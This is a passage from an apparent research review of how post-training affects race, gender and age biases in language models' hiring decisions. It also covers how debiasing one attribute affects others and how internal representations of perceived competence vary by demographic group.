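| Woman and older | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Black, woman and older | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |

Only the interaction between race and gender was large in any model. It ranged from −10 to +4 points in the base models and from −4 to +3 after post-training. Post-training removed it in Granite 4 and Gemma 3, where it had been strongly negative or nearly so. The next table shows these two models' interview rates for younger applicants, relative to white men.

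| Model | Black men | White women | Black women, if the effects add | Black women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, base | −2 | +5 | +3 | −7 |
| Granite 4, post-trained | +1 | +4 | +5 | +5 |
| Gemma 3, base | −5 | +4 | −1 | −6 |
| Gemma 3, post-trained | 0 | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Post-training may have reduced these two models' preference for familiar names rather than corrected a prejudice against Black women. Their base versions barely responded to whether an applicant's skills matched the job, and they had to answer by writing one of the two names. A model that gives skills little weight may write the more familiar name, and the study's names for Black women, such as Lakesha and Tomeka, may be rarer in web text than its names for the other groups. Post-training taught both models to weigh skills, which would weaken any effect of familiarity.

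In other models the interaction grew. Ernie 4.5 had none as a base model, but after post-training, Black women did 4 points worse than the separate effects of race and gender predict.

Post-training changed the effect of age more consistently. It lowered older applicants' chances by 3.6 points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. The added penalty was almost equal for women and men. The largest interaction between gender and age, in Nemotron Nano 3, was only −2 points, and that model still preferred women at both ages. The interaction was nearly absent with fixed profiles, which is consistent with the content of ChatGPT's résumés having caused the interaction in its scores, although the models and tasks differ.

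Bone and colleagues also tested a larger OLMo 3 model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning raised its penalty for older applicants from 5 points to 10, and the later stages barely changed it. Its preference for women was 2.6 points in the base model and 2.4 after the final stage. If the larger model's stories changed as the smaller one's did, post-training made it much more likely to write about women but did not increase its preference for them in hiring.

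For their main result on combinations, the researchers count an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose that person less than half the time. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ran from 2.9% to 8.3% with base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with post-trained ones. The researchers conclude that post-training widens inequality. The gap between the highest and lowest rates did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8. The rates vary more with age than with race or gender, so they are weak evidence of an interaction.

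### Training aimed at one attribute

Developers rarely disclose which biases their post-training targets, so these comparisons can't show what happens when training addresses gender alone. Experiments that target specific biases provide more direct evidence. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiased small models such as BERT only for gender and race, but their bias scores for socioeconomic status, nationality and religion also improved. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also found that trying to reduce one kind of bias often changes others, and that it can make models more biased and less coherent overall.

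Training aimed at gender can therefore change how a model treats class. These scores cover one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether the training changes how the model treats poor women in particular.

Muting one attribute could also affect every combination that includes it. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* reports that models simulating survey respondents most reliably dropped race and religion from combined personas, although these identities shape real opinions most. A speculative explanation is that post-training discourages models from generalising about race, so a simulated Black Republican may end up as just a Republican.

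### Perceived competence inside the model

An assistant may also keep an association that its answers no longer show. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such associations in the numbers that three small models compute while reading a prompt. They averaged these numbers over sentences in which a user claims expertise, then subtracted the average for sentences by beginners. The difference gives a direction that stands for expertise, and a prompt's score is its position along that direction. Pushing the models' internal numbers along it generally made their answers more complex, so the direction affects what they write.

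The researchers then added a description such as "I'm a woman" to questions from 20 professions, with or without the user's occupation. The scores differed more between demographic groups than the reading level of the answers did. Stating a relevant occupation usually narrowed the differences in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but changed the order of the groups little, which suggests that the associations formed during pretraining.

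Fuentes and Mueller also crossed gender with race. In Gemma 2 9B, Black and Hispanic women had the highest expertise scores and white men scored much lower, but Fuentes and Mueller do not compare these scores with an additive prediction. In a separate hiring test with 111 résumés, the published rates imply interactions between race and gender of −4.5, +3.6 and +0.9 points in the three models. Each of the Gemma models' hiring rates has a margin of error of 8 to 9 points, so these figures are weak evidence of an interaction. The main text states that internal signals differed between groups in this test, but the appendix reports no significant differences.

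Their question set could test the effect of seniority directly. For each profession, a quarter of the questions suit an apprentice, and the rest suit people with about 2, 10 and 20 years of experience. The published scores average over all four levels. Scoring each level separately would show whether the gap between women and men in perceived expertise changes with seniority.
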